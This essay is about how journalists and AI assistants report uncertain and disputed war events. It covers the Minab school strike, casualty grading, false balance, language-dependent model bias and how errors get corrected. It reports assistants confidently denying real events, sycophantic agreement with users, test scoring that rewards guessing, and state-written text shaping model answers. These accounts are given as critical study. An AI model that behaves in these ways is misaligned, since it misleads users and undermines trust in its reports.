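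Many writers worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. In 2020 the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. The figures concerned subjects such as unemployment and migration, so readers might react differently to uncertainty about who bombed a hospital.

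Some loss of trust in AI answers can be good. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted and followed them less, and their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they copied fewer of the AI's mistakes. "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People may therefore respond more to first-person doubt than to a general statement that something is unclear, which is another reason to make clear whose uncertainty it is.

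Confident errors also harm the news sources an AI summarizes, not just the AI company. In a BBC survey that *News Integrity in AI Assistants* cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

### False confidence and empty caution

The broadcasters behind that report found many cases of false confidence. Assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and a BBC evaluator complained that their summaries never gave "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'". In one case, two NASA astronauts had spent just over nine months on a mission planned for eight days. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why they had been stuck in space, it answered that they hadn't been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

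An answer's layout can convey confidence, as well as its wording. Perplexity added 19 links to an answer about the earthquake in Myanmar but referred to only three of them in the text. The broadcasters' *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* asks assistants, under the heading of context, to convey how much certainty is warranted. It also lists an "over-confident tone" as a separate error, judged against the facts available to the assistant, so an assistant can be over-confident even if its answer turns out to be right.

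OpenAI researchers blame part of the problem on tests that reward guessing. If a right answer gets one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" get zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right still adds 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

A developer could overcorrect by having the assistant hedge everything. The warning "This information may be inaccurate" applies to every answer, so it doesn't help readers tell which claims are more likely to be false. It may even do harm, because people who are used to skipping empty warnings will probably skip one that matters.

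Blanket hedging also protects the developer more than the reader, because the company can point to the warning if a claim turns out to be false. An assistant that writes "the situation remains unclear" about the Minab school gives no false detail, but it doesn't tell the reader that investigators have established where the missiles fell and roughly when.

### What a useful hedge specifies

The test of a hedge is whether the reader could do anything differently because of it. To pass, it generally needs to specify:

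- which claim is uncertain, since the death toll may be in doubt when the explosion isn't
- whether the assistant, a named outlet or every known investigator has failed to settle it
- why, for example because the assistant ran no search, reporters can't reach the site or the sources conflict
- how likely the claim is, if there is a basis for an estimate
- what evidence would change the assessment, and when the assistant last looked for it

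ICD 203 already covers much of this. Under it, analysts should note the causes of uncertainty and, where appropriate, the signs that would change a judgement.

Someone living below a dam in a war zone might ask whether it has burst. "Reports suggest the dam may have been damaged, but the situation is unclear" tells them little they didn't already know. An assistant could instead write: "The regional governor said at 8:50 a.m. that the dam had burst. As of 9:15 I've found no pictures and no other witness. I can't give you a reliable probability. The river gauge at the bridge publishes a reading every ten minutes, and a sudden rise would strongly support the governor's statement. If you live on low ground, it's safer not to wait for that reading."

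An answer that did this for every sentence would be unreadable, so the assistant has to do it for the claims that matter most to the user's decision and state well-established claims plainly. In the dam answer, the time of the governor's statement needs no hedge if the assistant has read the statement itself.

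## How rival accounts of an event are weighed

When two parties give incompatible accounts, the writer has to decide how to present them, and careful hedging isn't enough. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and Kremlin-aligned outlets then blamed Ukraine for the damage, according to NPR. "Russia and Ukraine blame each other" would have been accurate but misleading. A similar sentence about the explosion at al-Ahli hospital was a fair summary that evening, because no independent investigator had yet examined the evidence.

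When accounts conflict, the writer has to work out whether the evidence is divided or an interested party is denying what the evidence shows. A bare denial is usually weak evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an army shelled a market, and that the army denies every strike it didn't carry out and 95% of the deadly strikes it did. Its denial multiplies the odds by 0.95, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 49%. An admission would make its responsibility practically certain, because armies rarely confess to strikes they didn't carry out. If the army publishes a radar track along with its denial, then although the denial adds very little, the track may change the probability a lot.

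### False balance and the "view from nowhere"

False balance means presenting two accounts as roughly equal when the evidence strongly favours one. The best-known example is news coverage of climate change. In a 2004 study of 636 articles from four American newspapers, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that about 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it.

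When an answer gives two sides equal space, stating how many experts support each side may not correct the impression that experts are more divided than they are. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts were on each side of various questions. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts than participants who saw only the numbers. An AI answer with one bullet for each side could easily have the same effect.

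The American press critic Jay Rosen blames false balance on the way reporters try to earn trust. He took the phrase "view from nowhere" from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and applied it to journalists who claim authority by presenting themselves as having no viewpoint. Rosen objects that everybody has one, and that taking a position halfway between two parties doesn't show who is right. He would rather reporters disclosed their viewpoints and showed their evidence. An AI answer that says "As an AI, I don't take sides" relies on the same claim to authority.

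The main argument for impartial reporting is that it protects against premature judgement. In 2020 the Washington Post described the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory as debunked, and a year later it had to amend the article. A reporter who had written "Most virologists think this unlikely, but nobody has traced the virus to its source" would have had nothing to correct. This argument is strongest in the first hours after an event and weakens as evidence accumulates, so it conflicts with Rosen's less than it seems to.

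Under Ofcom's *Broadcast Code guidance section 5*, due impartiality in British broadcasting does not mean equal time for every view. The BBC's *Section 2 Impartiality* uses a standard of "due weight", allows judgements based on evidence and warns against false equivalence.

Michael Prescott, a former adviser on the BBC's editorial standards, thought the BBC should have balanced a critical film about Donald Trump with an equally aggressive one about Kamala Harris. Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump* calls this a bizarre notion of editorial equivalence, which seems right, since the need for such a film depended on what Harris had done. The magazine also cites detailed critiques that accuse the BBC of favouring Israel, while Prescott accused it of the opposite. Complaints from both sides don't show that the coverage is accurate, because one side may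 be wrong.

### Grading a disputed air strike

Casualty recorders have to enter thousands of disputed incidents in a database, so they can't settle for "both sides disagree". Airwars' *Methodology* uses these grades for reports that an attack harmed civilians:

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A specific party to the conflict has accepted responsibility |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, and a party probably or certainly carried out an attack nearby |
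| Weak | There is only one source, though it may supply names and pictures |
| Contested | There are competing claims about who was responsible |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, someone else was most likely responsible, or there was probably no civilian harm |

An explosion in Mosul illustrates these definitions. On 17 March 2017, during the battle to retake the city from Islamic State, a house in the al-Jadida district collapsed on the families sheltering inside.

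| Date | New information | Grade under Airwars' definitions |
|---|---|---|
| First reports | Residents and local officials blame an air strike by the US-led Coalition and speak of as many as 200 bodies | Fair |
| 25–26 March | The Coalition says it struck that location; the Iraqi military reports 61 bodies, blames Islamic State explosives and says it found no sign of an air strike | Contested |
| 25 May | US investigators accept that an American bomb set off the collapse, and report 105 civilians dead and 36 missing | Confirmed |

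The middle grade makes the dispute look more even than it was. By 26 March the Coalition had said that it bombed the location. That statement went against its own interest, so it was much better evidence than the Iraqi military's denial.

The final "Confirmed" grade also means only that the responsible party confirmed the strike and the deaths. The reason so many people died was still in dispute. The US investigators said their bomb, aimed at two snipers, had detonated explosives that Islamic State had placed in the house, and that the bomb alone couldn't have brought the building down. Some residents denied there had been any explosives. An assistant that reads "Confirmed" in a database therefore shouldn't tell the user that the whole American account is established.

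The top grade, "confirmed", requires an admission, so a government that never admits anything can keep all its strikes out of it, however good the evidence. The missile strike on the Minab school would still not qualify if the US hadn't accepted responsibility. An assistant should therefore explain that the grade records an admission, and should not rank incidents by it.

For Gaza, Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) separates the question of who carried out a strike from whether it harmed civilians. It also relaxes the standard for "Fair", so that one source naming the attacker is enough in an otherwise credible incident. Local sources rarely name Israel because they take its responsibility for granted. The adjustment is reasonable, but it builds in an assumption about who carried out the strikes, so Airwars still labels the attribution a "single source claim".

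Keeping contested cases separate also affects totals. In 2022 Airwars recorded 13 incidents in which the Coalition allegedly harmed civilians. In 10, local sources blamed only the Coalition, and between seven and 13 civilians reportedly died. In the other three, it was unclear whether the Coalition, its Syrian allies or Islamic State was responsible, and these could account for up to 15 more deaths. Including those deaths in the total would roughly double the maximum, but omitting them would hide deaths that the Coalition may have caused.

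### Ranges and minimum counts

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project that records war deaths worldwide, gives three estimates of the death toll for each event. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines the low estimate as the most conservative one in the sources, the best estimate as the most reliable, and the high estimate as the highest that is still reliable.

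For al-Jadida, the figures available in late March would give a low estimate of 61 and a high estimate of 200. After the American investigation, 105 is a sensible best estimate. The high estimate could fall to 141, which includes the missing, or stay at 200, depending on how much the analyst trusts the local officials. Setting a range still requires judgement, but readers can see how much the figures depend on it.

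Sometimes the low and best death estimates for an event are zero and only the high one is positive. According to the *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026), this can mean that the main source is possibly biased but still plausible, or that it isn't clear which group to blame. An assistant that reported only the best estimate would tell the user that nobody died.

The codebook also converts vague words into numbers. "Dozens" becomes 24, "hundreds" becomes 200, and "neutralized" becomes 0 unless the context shows that it means killed. These are cautious conventions for statistics, but an assistant that finds 24 in the dataset might report it as an exact death toll when the source said only "dozens".

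The ranges are also narrower than the real uncertainty. *The underreported death toll of wars* combined a survey of UCDP's coders with a statistical model and concluded that UCDP tends to underestimate deaths. This is partly because it requires some verification of every death and disregards figures it doesn't trust.

UN human rights monitors publish only the deaths they have verified. By June 2022 they had verified 1,348 civilian deaths in the Ukrainian city of Mariupol, and they said the true number was probably thousands higher. Ukrainian officials put it above 20,000. An assistant that presented the two figures as rival estimates would invent a dispute, because the UN figure is a minimum and doesn't contradict the Ukrainian one, which still needs its own evidence.

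### "Terrorist", "genocide" and "massacre"

Parties may agree on what happened but disagree about what to call it. The BBC lets its journalists use "terrorist" only with attribution because the word carries a value judgement and can be a barrier to understanding, according to guidelines quoted in Press Gazette's *BBC defends decision not to use word terrorist in Hamas reporting*. The BBC asks reporters to describe what happened instead. Whittle, who was the BBC's controller of editorial policy, wrote that this lets audiences make their own assessments.

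Critics have attacked the rule on two grounds. *Response to the BBC Editorial Guidelines Consultation* objects that a draft of the latest version is contrary to English law. The UK government has banned Hamas as a terrorist organisation, and belonging to it is a crime. Reaction's *The BBC has blundered call Hamas what it is a terrorist organisation* argues that withholding an accurate word is itself a value judgement.

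The second criticism is partly right, because the alternatives to "terrorist" aren't neutral either. "Militant" is a mild word for someone who has shot unarmed people at a music festival. But "Hamas gunmen killed hundreds of people at a music festival" gives readers much more information than "terrorists attacked Israel", and most readers can condemn the attack without the label.

The legal argument is weaker, because a ban establishes only that a government has designated a group, and governments also use such lists against peaceful opponents. In 2022 Russia added the opposition leader Alexei Navalny to its list of terrorists and extremists. An assistant that adopted every government's designations in its own voice would have had to call him a terrorist. It can instead attribute the designation, as in "Hamas, which the UK and the US designate a terrorist organisation". This wording is accurate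 and includes the fact the critics want readers to have.

"Genocide" has a legal definition: certain acts, including killing, that someone commits with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The intent is usually the hardest part to prove. News reports use the word for statements of very different legal weight:

| Type of statement | Example | What it establishes |
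|---|---|---|
| Allegation | In December 2023 South Africa accused Israel of genocide in Gaza at the International Court of Justice | That South Africa made the accusation |
| Interim order | In January 2024 the court ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts | That the case met the conditions for urgent protection, not that genocide had happened |
| Finding by an inquiry | In September 2025 a UN commission concluded that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel rejects | What the commission concluded from its evidence, without a trial |
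| Final judgment | In 2007 the court found that the killings at Srebrenica in Bosnia in 1995 were genocide | That a court reached this finding after hearing both sides |

Many headlines reported the International Court of Justice's January 2024 order in South Africa's case against Israel as a finding that genocide was "plausible". Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later explained that the judges had found it plausible that Palestinians had a right to protection from genocide, but had not decided whether the accusation itself was plausible.

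Many Bosnian Serb politicians still deny that Srebrenica was genocide. An assistant should report this as a denial of an established finding, not as one of two views. But when no court has ruled on an event, the assistant shouldn't treat the lack of a judgment as evidence that no genocide occurred. Courts can take years to rule, and the Srebrenica judgment came twelve years after the killings.

"Massacre" has no legal definition, so no court can settle whether it applies. The word usually means the deliberate killing of many people who can't defend themselves. If the evidence supports each part of that description, a writer can use it. If an army says the dead were armed fighters, a writer should report what is known about who they were before choosing a label.

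### When the language of the question changes the answer

Unlike a newspaper, which prints one version of a story, an AI assistant writes a new one for each user, and its account can vary with the user's language. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular Israeli and Turkish air strikes. They asked about the Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about the Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurdish. The estimates were 34% lower (±11 percentage points) in the attacker's language, Hebrew or Turkish. In those languages, the model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened or to describe an attack by the other side.

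When the researchers compared the answers with Arabic news reports published soon after the strikes, the model's tolls were too high in both languages, so the higher figures weren't more accurate. The model had apparently confused the tolls of little-known strikes with those of famous strikes or whole wars. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but more recent studies have found that language still affects how models describe political disputes.

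Waight, Yang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the cause in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, July 2026). They searched a large public collection of Chinese web text that developers can use for training, and found that 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with material that the Chinese state had written or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites.

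The researchers then trained a small open model on articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to that government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on other Chinese news or ordinary web text had weaker effects.

Nobody outside the companies can run that experiment on a commercial model, so the researchers compared its answers in two languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers about China without knowing which language had produced them. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, the less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its language tended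 to be compared with those in English. The researchers have since replicated the commercial-model audits with newer models.

The researchers concede that no single study in the series is decisive. A favourable answer isn't necessarily false, and none of the studies tested how models describe a particular disputed event.

Three newer models show a similar pattern on the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (complete agreement with Ukraine's side) to 100 (complete agreement with Russia's), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, the main language of the Central African Republic. The average favoured Ukraine in all 112 languages, but less strongly in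 the languages of countries where more people view Russia favourably.

An assistant need not score zero. One of the statements is that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and an assistant has no duty to agree with this as often as with its counterpart. The differences between languages are harder to defend, because the evidence doesn't change with the language.

Researchers disagree about where these differences come from. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's answers, and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models on Russian disinformation and found that language changed the answers, but not always in the expected way. One suggested explanation is that Russian-language writers have spent decades arguing against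 those narratives, so Russian training text may contain more rebuttals.

A model may also treat the same event differently depending on which countries are named. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave seven open models pairs of scenarios about war crimes, genocide and other violations of international law, identical except for the countries' names. Every model treated countries in tension or at war more unevenly than fictional or uncontested ones. A newsroom can run the same test on a draft by swapping the names and asking whether it would still print the sentence.

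Searching in several languages seems to help. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model answered questions about disputed territories using Wikipedia. Its answers were most consistent when it could search in many languages, while searching in only one increased bias. Consistent answers can still be wrong, however, because a model could accept the same false story in every language.

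### Yielding to the user, and tests of even-handedness

Models also tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that a model's accuracy could fall by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that made the model too flattering and agreeable.

Chatbots now handle false stories in the news better. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. All six chatbots rejected the premise of "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Overall, they debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. This test is easier than many real conversations because the user asks once and doesn't argue. In a better test, one user would say she is Bosnian and another would say he is Serbian, both would object to the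 first answer about Srebrenica, and testers would check that both replies still include the court's finding.

Developers have published their own measurements of political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI reported results from about 500 questions on 100 topics, and scored its GPT-5 models about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. Among other things, it measured whether answers amplified the user's political slant. A month later Anthropic published a test of whether models give equally thorough help to opposing political positions. It used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as essays for and against the same policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Each company chose the questions and graded the answers with one of its own models. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

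Equal treatment is a good standard for essays on tax policy, where people disagree about values as well as facts, but it would be a bad one for the question of who shelled the monastery. A model that argued with equal depth and confidence that Russia did and that Ukraine did would score very well on even-handedness while producing false balance. A test for disputed events would need to mix cases where investigators have established the answer with cases where they haven't, and should penalize a model for treating them alike.

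### Testing a rule for disputed events

One possible rule for an assistant would be to give each account space in proportion to its evidence, name the parties' interests, and state which points both sides accept. For al-Jadida, that might produce this answer:

An American bomb hit the house on 17 March 2017 and at least 105 civilians died, both of which the US has accepted. The US says explosives placed there by Islamic State made the house collapse, which would reduce the US share of the blame. Some residents say there were no explosives. The Iraqi military, which was fighting alongside the US, first said there was no sign of an air strike.

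The points both sides accept are often the most useful part of such an answer. By January 2019 the Coalition had acknowledged at least 1,257 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, while independent monitors reported between 7,500 and 12,085, according to The Conversation's *Syria and Iraq RAF killed only one civilian in airstrikes*. Both sides accept that the Coalition killed more than a thousand civilians, so an answer can state that as fact and describe only the number of further deaths as disputed.

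Besides the points all parties agree on, the assistant should state what physical evidence has established, even if some parties dispute it. Otherwise, a government could keep a fact out of the answer by denying it.

Naming a source's interests helps because they suggest which way its claims are likely to be wrong. Steinert and Kazenwadel explain why attackers may deny or play down deaths and why the people under attack may exaggerate them. A statistical study of the war in Ukraine, *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, found that both sides probably overstate the enemy's losses and that Russian sources understate Russia's own. But an interest doesn't show that a claim is false, and the residents of al-Jadida knew more about the house than anyone in Washington.

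The part about how much space to give each account is the weakest. A false story may take one sentence to tell and five to refute, so word count is a poor measure of fairness. The order of the accounts and the verbs used to report them matter more. An answer about the monastery should open with the fact that Russia shelled it and then explain the false claim, at whatever length the user needs.

Evidence can also be scarce because one side has hidden it. If an army keeps investigators away from a village, judging the accounts only by the available evidence would reward the army for doing so. The assistant should say who controls access and give missing evidence less weight in that party's favour than it normally would.

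### Who gets to judge

The hardest objection is that somebody has to decide what the evidence shows. If assistants do it, a few companies will decide for hundreds of millions of people. *Poli-Bias* warns that biased answers could concentrate informational power in the organisations that develop these models. Waight and colleagues' findings suggest that a government might also gain some of that power without owning a model, by filling the web with its own version of events.

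Editors also judge evidence, but there are many of them. Suppose three newspapers each have an independent 10% chance of blaming the wrong side. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%, and a reader who sees them disagree has a reason to be careful. If everyone instead asks one assistant with the same error rate, there is a 10% chance that they all get the same wrong answer, and they see no disagreement that would give them reason to doubt it. Newspapers often share sources, so the true difference is smaller but still considerable.

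Giving every account equal space wouldn't remove the problem, because the company would still be choosing which accounts to include, and it would be helping whichever party gained most from confusion. The Kremlin-aligned outlets would have succeeded even without convincing readers that Ukraine had shelled the monastery, as long as readers concluded that nobody could know who had.

An AI assistant should limit what it decides for itself. It can state a conclusion when the physical evidence is strong and independent investigators have published their reasoning, and it can name those investigators so that users can take any objections to them. It can report which court or government has applied a word like "genocide" without judging whether the word applies. When competent investigators disagree after examining the same evidence, it should explain what they disagree about without choosing a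 side.

Outsiders also need a way to check for patterns across many answers, which individual users can't see. A developer could publish the assistant's answers to a fixed set of disputed events, in many languages, every time it changes the model. That would have exposed the gap between the death tolls given in Hebrew and Arabic answers without anyone having to trust the company. But outsiders would still have no power to change the answers, and a developer under government pressure could stop publishing them.

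## How reports are updated and errors corrected

Readers can point out mistakes in a newspaper's articles, and newsrooms have rules for correcting them. Reuters tells its journalists to correct errors promptly and clearly, and not to disguise or bury the correction in a later story.

### Updates and corrections

During a breaking story, many newsrooms run a live page, where reporters add short, timestamped entries at the top and leave the older ones below. The first day of reporting on the Minab school shows why the times matter. Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026), from a Kurdish human rights group, lists the tolls that Iranian state media gave: five dead at first, then 24, 40, 53, 65 and 85. By the evening officials were saying 108. An entry that reads "State media say 40 people have died", with the time beside it, stays accurate after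 the toll rises, but would become wrong without the attribution and the time.

Newsrooms distinguish several kinds of change to a published text:

- **An update** adds news to a text that was right when it appeared. Thomas (2026), in *What do we know about the airstrike on a school in Iran?*, ends with a note that Euronews added a law professor's comments on 18 March.
- **A correction** replaces a false statement and admits that it was false.
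- **A clarification** deals with a statement that was accurate but likely to mislead.
- **An editors' note** explains a larger failure, such as the New York Times's early reliance on Hamas's claims about al-Ahli hospital.

An expert quoted in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Correcting the record* doesn't want newsrooms to call updates corrections, because a long list of "corrections" may damage trust. Calling a correction an update is more tempting, since only the correction is embarrassing. Under Reuters' *Criteria 6.5*, journalists should never use an update to overwrite a mistake.

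A correction needs a permanent record of what was wrong, a way to reach the people who read the error, and someone responsible for publishing the correction. The record lets people complain long afterwards. In autumn 2025, Ofcom closed a complaint about the accuracy of a BBC live page from January 2024, at least 19 months earlier. The BBC had already upheld the complaint at least in part, and people could still identify the page it concerned.

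The BBC (2025) requires staff to correct serious errors in permanently available material and acknowledge them "in a timely manner". It added those words after the media-monitoring group Camera UK complained that online corrections took too long. Staff should normally make clear what they have changed, and remove material only in exceptional cases. For smaller mistakes in on-demand programmes, a correction must be visible before the programme plays again.

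Reaching the people who saw the original error is harder. In February 2021 the BBC's six o'clock news misreported comments by Alex Salmond, a former first minister of Scotland. The BBC acknowledged the error publicly and posted a summary on its complaints website, and the reporter posted a clarification on Twitter. Ofcom's *BBC News at Six, BBC 1, 26 February 2021, 1800* records that people still complained about the lack of an on-air apology. Their complaint was reasonable, because few people who watch the evening news read the BBC's complaints website. Newspaper corrections can also be missed. *Due Prominence in Digital Media*, by IPSO, a British press regulator, notes that many publications have no established corrections page online and that social media posts are easy to overlook.

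A Reuters reporter can write a correction, but only a regional editing desk can publish it. Desk heads consult specialist editors or bureau chiefs, then decide whether to correct a story or "kill" it, which means withdrawing it completely.

Reuters had to change how it corrected errors in 2011, after the columnist David Cay Johnston mistook taxes that News Corp had paid for refunds it had received. Reuters had traditionally sent other publishers an advisory when a story was wrong, but this did little for people reading the column on the Reuters website. It decided to also put a notice at the top of the article and strike through the mistake, according to The Baron (2011), a website for former Reuters staff.

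The website also carried a second, automatically generated copy of the column, which is partly why Reuters missed a reader's comment pointing out the mistake. Poynter (2011) adds that editors could delete the automatic copies but not edit them. An AI assistant makes this problem much worse because it writes a new version for every user.

### "That didn't happen"

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several AI assistants about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's answer, which began "That didn't happen" and denied both an invasion and the capture.

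Wired called this expected behaviour, because the version it used had training data only up to September 2024. But when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault was probably in the automatic decision whether to search. Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't do it for every question, and the companies don't disclose what triggers a search. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources.

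Two tries with one question can't show how often ChatGPT makes this mistake, but they do show that a training cut-off isn't enough to explain it. CJR argues that the product is defective when a company advertises live search and the assistant doesn't use it for an obvious news question. This seems right to me only in the ordinary sense of "defective", and courts may see it differently.

ChatGPT had confused "I have no record of this" with "This did not happen". A model whose training data ends in September 2024 has no record of a raid in January 2026 whether or not the raid took place, so the missing record doesn't change the odds that it did. A failed search, by contrast, can be evidence. Hours after the capture of a president, a working search would almost certainly find reports of it, so finding none would be strong evidence against the story. A failed search would be much weaker evidence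 five minutes after the raid, or if the story were about a skirmish in a village.

Perplexity's answer was worse in that it suggested the user had been misled. It said that credible reporting didn't support the question's premise, and that sensational claims about a capture probably came from misinformation. CJR calls the answer technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", but that is generous, since the answer also stated, without a date, that no invasion had led to his capture.

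Without searching, an assistant could have written: "My information ends in September 2024, when Maduro was in office. I haven't searched for later news, so I can't tell you whether the US has captured him." An assistant that can search should do so instead of giving this answer.

Developers can't solve this by making models more accepting of users' claims, because some models already accept false premises too readily, as Suzgun and colleagues found. Training a model to challenge surprising premises should reduce that error. But a model working from memory alone can't distinguish a false premise from recent news, so the same training will also make it more likely to deny real events that are surprising, which are common in wars.

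### Why AI answers are hard to correct

ChatGPT's correct answer on 5 January reached people who had read the denial on 3 January only if they asked again. A newspaper could have put a notice on the article. An AI answer has no public page, and the next person who asks gets a newly written answer that may be correct, repeat the error or contain a different one.

Even if a user saves a conversation with an AI, it is private, so other people can't find a mistake in it and point it out. If a newspaper has a million readers, any of them might notice an error in an article, but an AI answer often has only one reader, who asked because they didn't know the answer and may not recognize a mistake.

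One fault can also produce thousands of wrong answers that nobody traces to the same cause. If an assistant gets a question wrong 20% of the time and 50,000 people ask it, about 10,000 of them get a wrong answer. A tester who tries the question three times has a 51% chance of seeing only correct answers, and may conclude that the users who complained were mistaken.

Who should correct an error depends on where it started. If a newspaper misreports a death toll and an assistant repeats it with attribution, the newspaper has to correct its article, and the assistant has to find the correction. If the assistant invents the toll or fails to search, only the developer can fix the cause. Warning users that chatbots may be out of date makes them responsible for the assistant's decision about whether to search, which they can't see.

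Complaining to the developer doesn't always help. Robby Starbuck says Google's AI made false statements about him even after he wrote to its legal department. An editor who received such a letter could change the article that afternoon, but Google would have had to stop its models from generating the same accusations in new words.

### What could replace a correction

Errors are easiest to correct when the user returns to the same conversation. The assistant can follow the Reuters rule almost exactly, by starting with the mistake: "I told you on Saturday that the US had not captured Maduro. That was wrong, and I hadn't searched for news." Giving the right answer without mentioning the earlier one would hide the correction. The assistant should also say what new evidence changed its answer, because models sometimes apologise for correct answers just because a user objects.

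An assistant should date its search as well as its sources' claims, because this takes little effort and helps readers see when an answer may be out of date. The BBC does something similar with old programmes. When several organisations wanted it to update archive material that had gone out of date, it declined, partly because this was impractical, but told programme makers to label such material as archive where appropriate. However, a date doesn't help readers see that an answer was wrong from the start.

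To reach people who have already read a wrong answer, the developer has to send or display a notice. The developer should adapt the BBC's rule for on-demand programmes and show the correction above the wrong answer when a user reopens an old conversation. For a dangerous error, such as a wrong evacuation route, the developer should send a message at once.

Finding the affected conversations is the difficult part. If the software records which pages each answer used, it can flag those answers when a publisher corrects a page. This method won't catch invented claims, which have no source page. To find those, the developer would have to search the text of private conversations, and many users would reasonably object. People who weren't logged in or have deleted their history would get no notice. Developers should reserve notices for errors, since a user who received one every time the Minab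 death toll changed would soon stop reading them.

A public error log would let outsiders see problems that individual users can't. For each confirmed error, it could list the false claim, the dates, a rough number of affected conversations, the cause and the fix. The AI Incident Database already collects some cases, but its editors can't see users' conversations with a company's AI. Companies have a legal reason to resist, because an entry about a named person would help prove that the company knew a claim was false. They may also worry about their reputation, though in a 2018 survey cited in PBS's *Be Transparent About Corrections*, 86% of respondents called quick and open corrections "very important".

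Finally, the developer can fix the cause. Blocking one false sentence is the closest equivalent to correcting an article, but the model may make the same claim in other words. Changing the rule for when the assistant searches would have prevented the Maduro error and many others like it. The developer needs to test either fix many times. Even after 299 correct answers in a row, the developer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%.

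### Who struck the school in Minab?

A good answer to this question changed greatly between March and September 2026, and most of the changes were updates.

On 1 March, the reported death toll was still changing. Iran's education ministry announced that 149 students had died, according to Airwars (2026), while ABC News' *Iranian officials claim school hit during US-Israeli army strikes* (2026) gives a total of 165 from Iran's leaders and state television. Reporters couldn't check either figure at the school because Iran didn't let foreign journalists visit, as The Times of Israel's *Responsibility unclear for strike on girls’ school* explains.

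Iran blamed the US and Israel. US Central Command said it was looking into the reports, and an Israeli military spokesman told reporters he was "not aware of an Israeli or an American strike there", according to AFP's *Alleged strike on Iran school*. Supporters of Iran's former monarchy were blaming a misfired Iranian rocket. Under Reuters' *Standards & Values*, reporters should be explicit about what they don't know, and that evening an assistant could have written:

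> As of the evening of 1 March, I've found no independent investigation that establishes who struck the school. Iran blames the US and Israel, which were bombing the country that morning. The school is next to an Iranian naval base, so a strike aimed at the base is a plausible explanation. The US military says it is looking into the reports, and the Israeli military says it isn't aware of an Israeli or American strike there. Some people online blame a misfired Iranian rocket. Their picture of the launch shows snow-capped mountains, which you can't see from Minab, but that doesn't rule out a misfire. Weapon fragments or footage of the impact would help settle the question. Iranian state television says 165 people died, but I found no independent count.

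**9 March.** Much more evidence was available eight days later:

- **2 March:** Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Pentagon would investigate "if that was our strike", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.
- **5 March:** Reuters reported that US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.
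- **7 March:** President Trump said the strike "was done by Iran". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing beside him, said the US was investigating.
- **8 March:** Bellingcat identified a US-made Tomahawk missile in a video of the neighbouring compound.
- **9 March:** CBS News also reported that a preliminary US assessment considered the US "likely" responsible. Trump said that Iran had Tomahawks too, then that he didn't know enough about it and would accept the investigation's findings.

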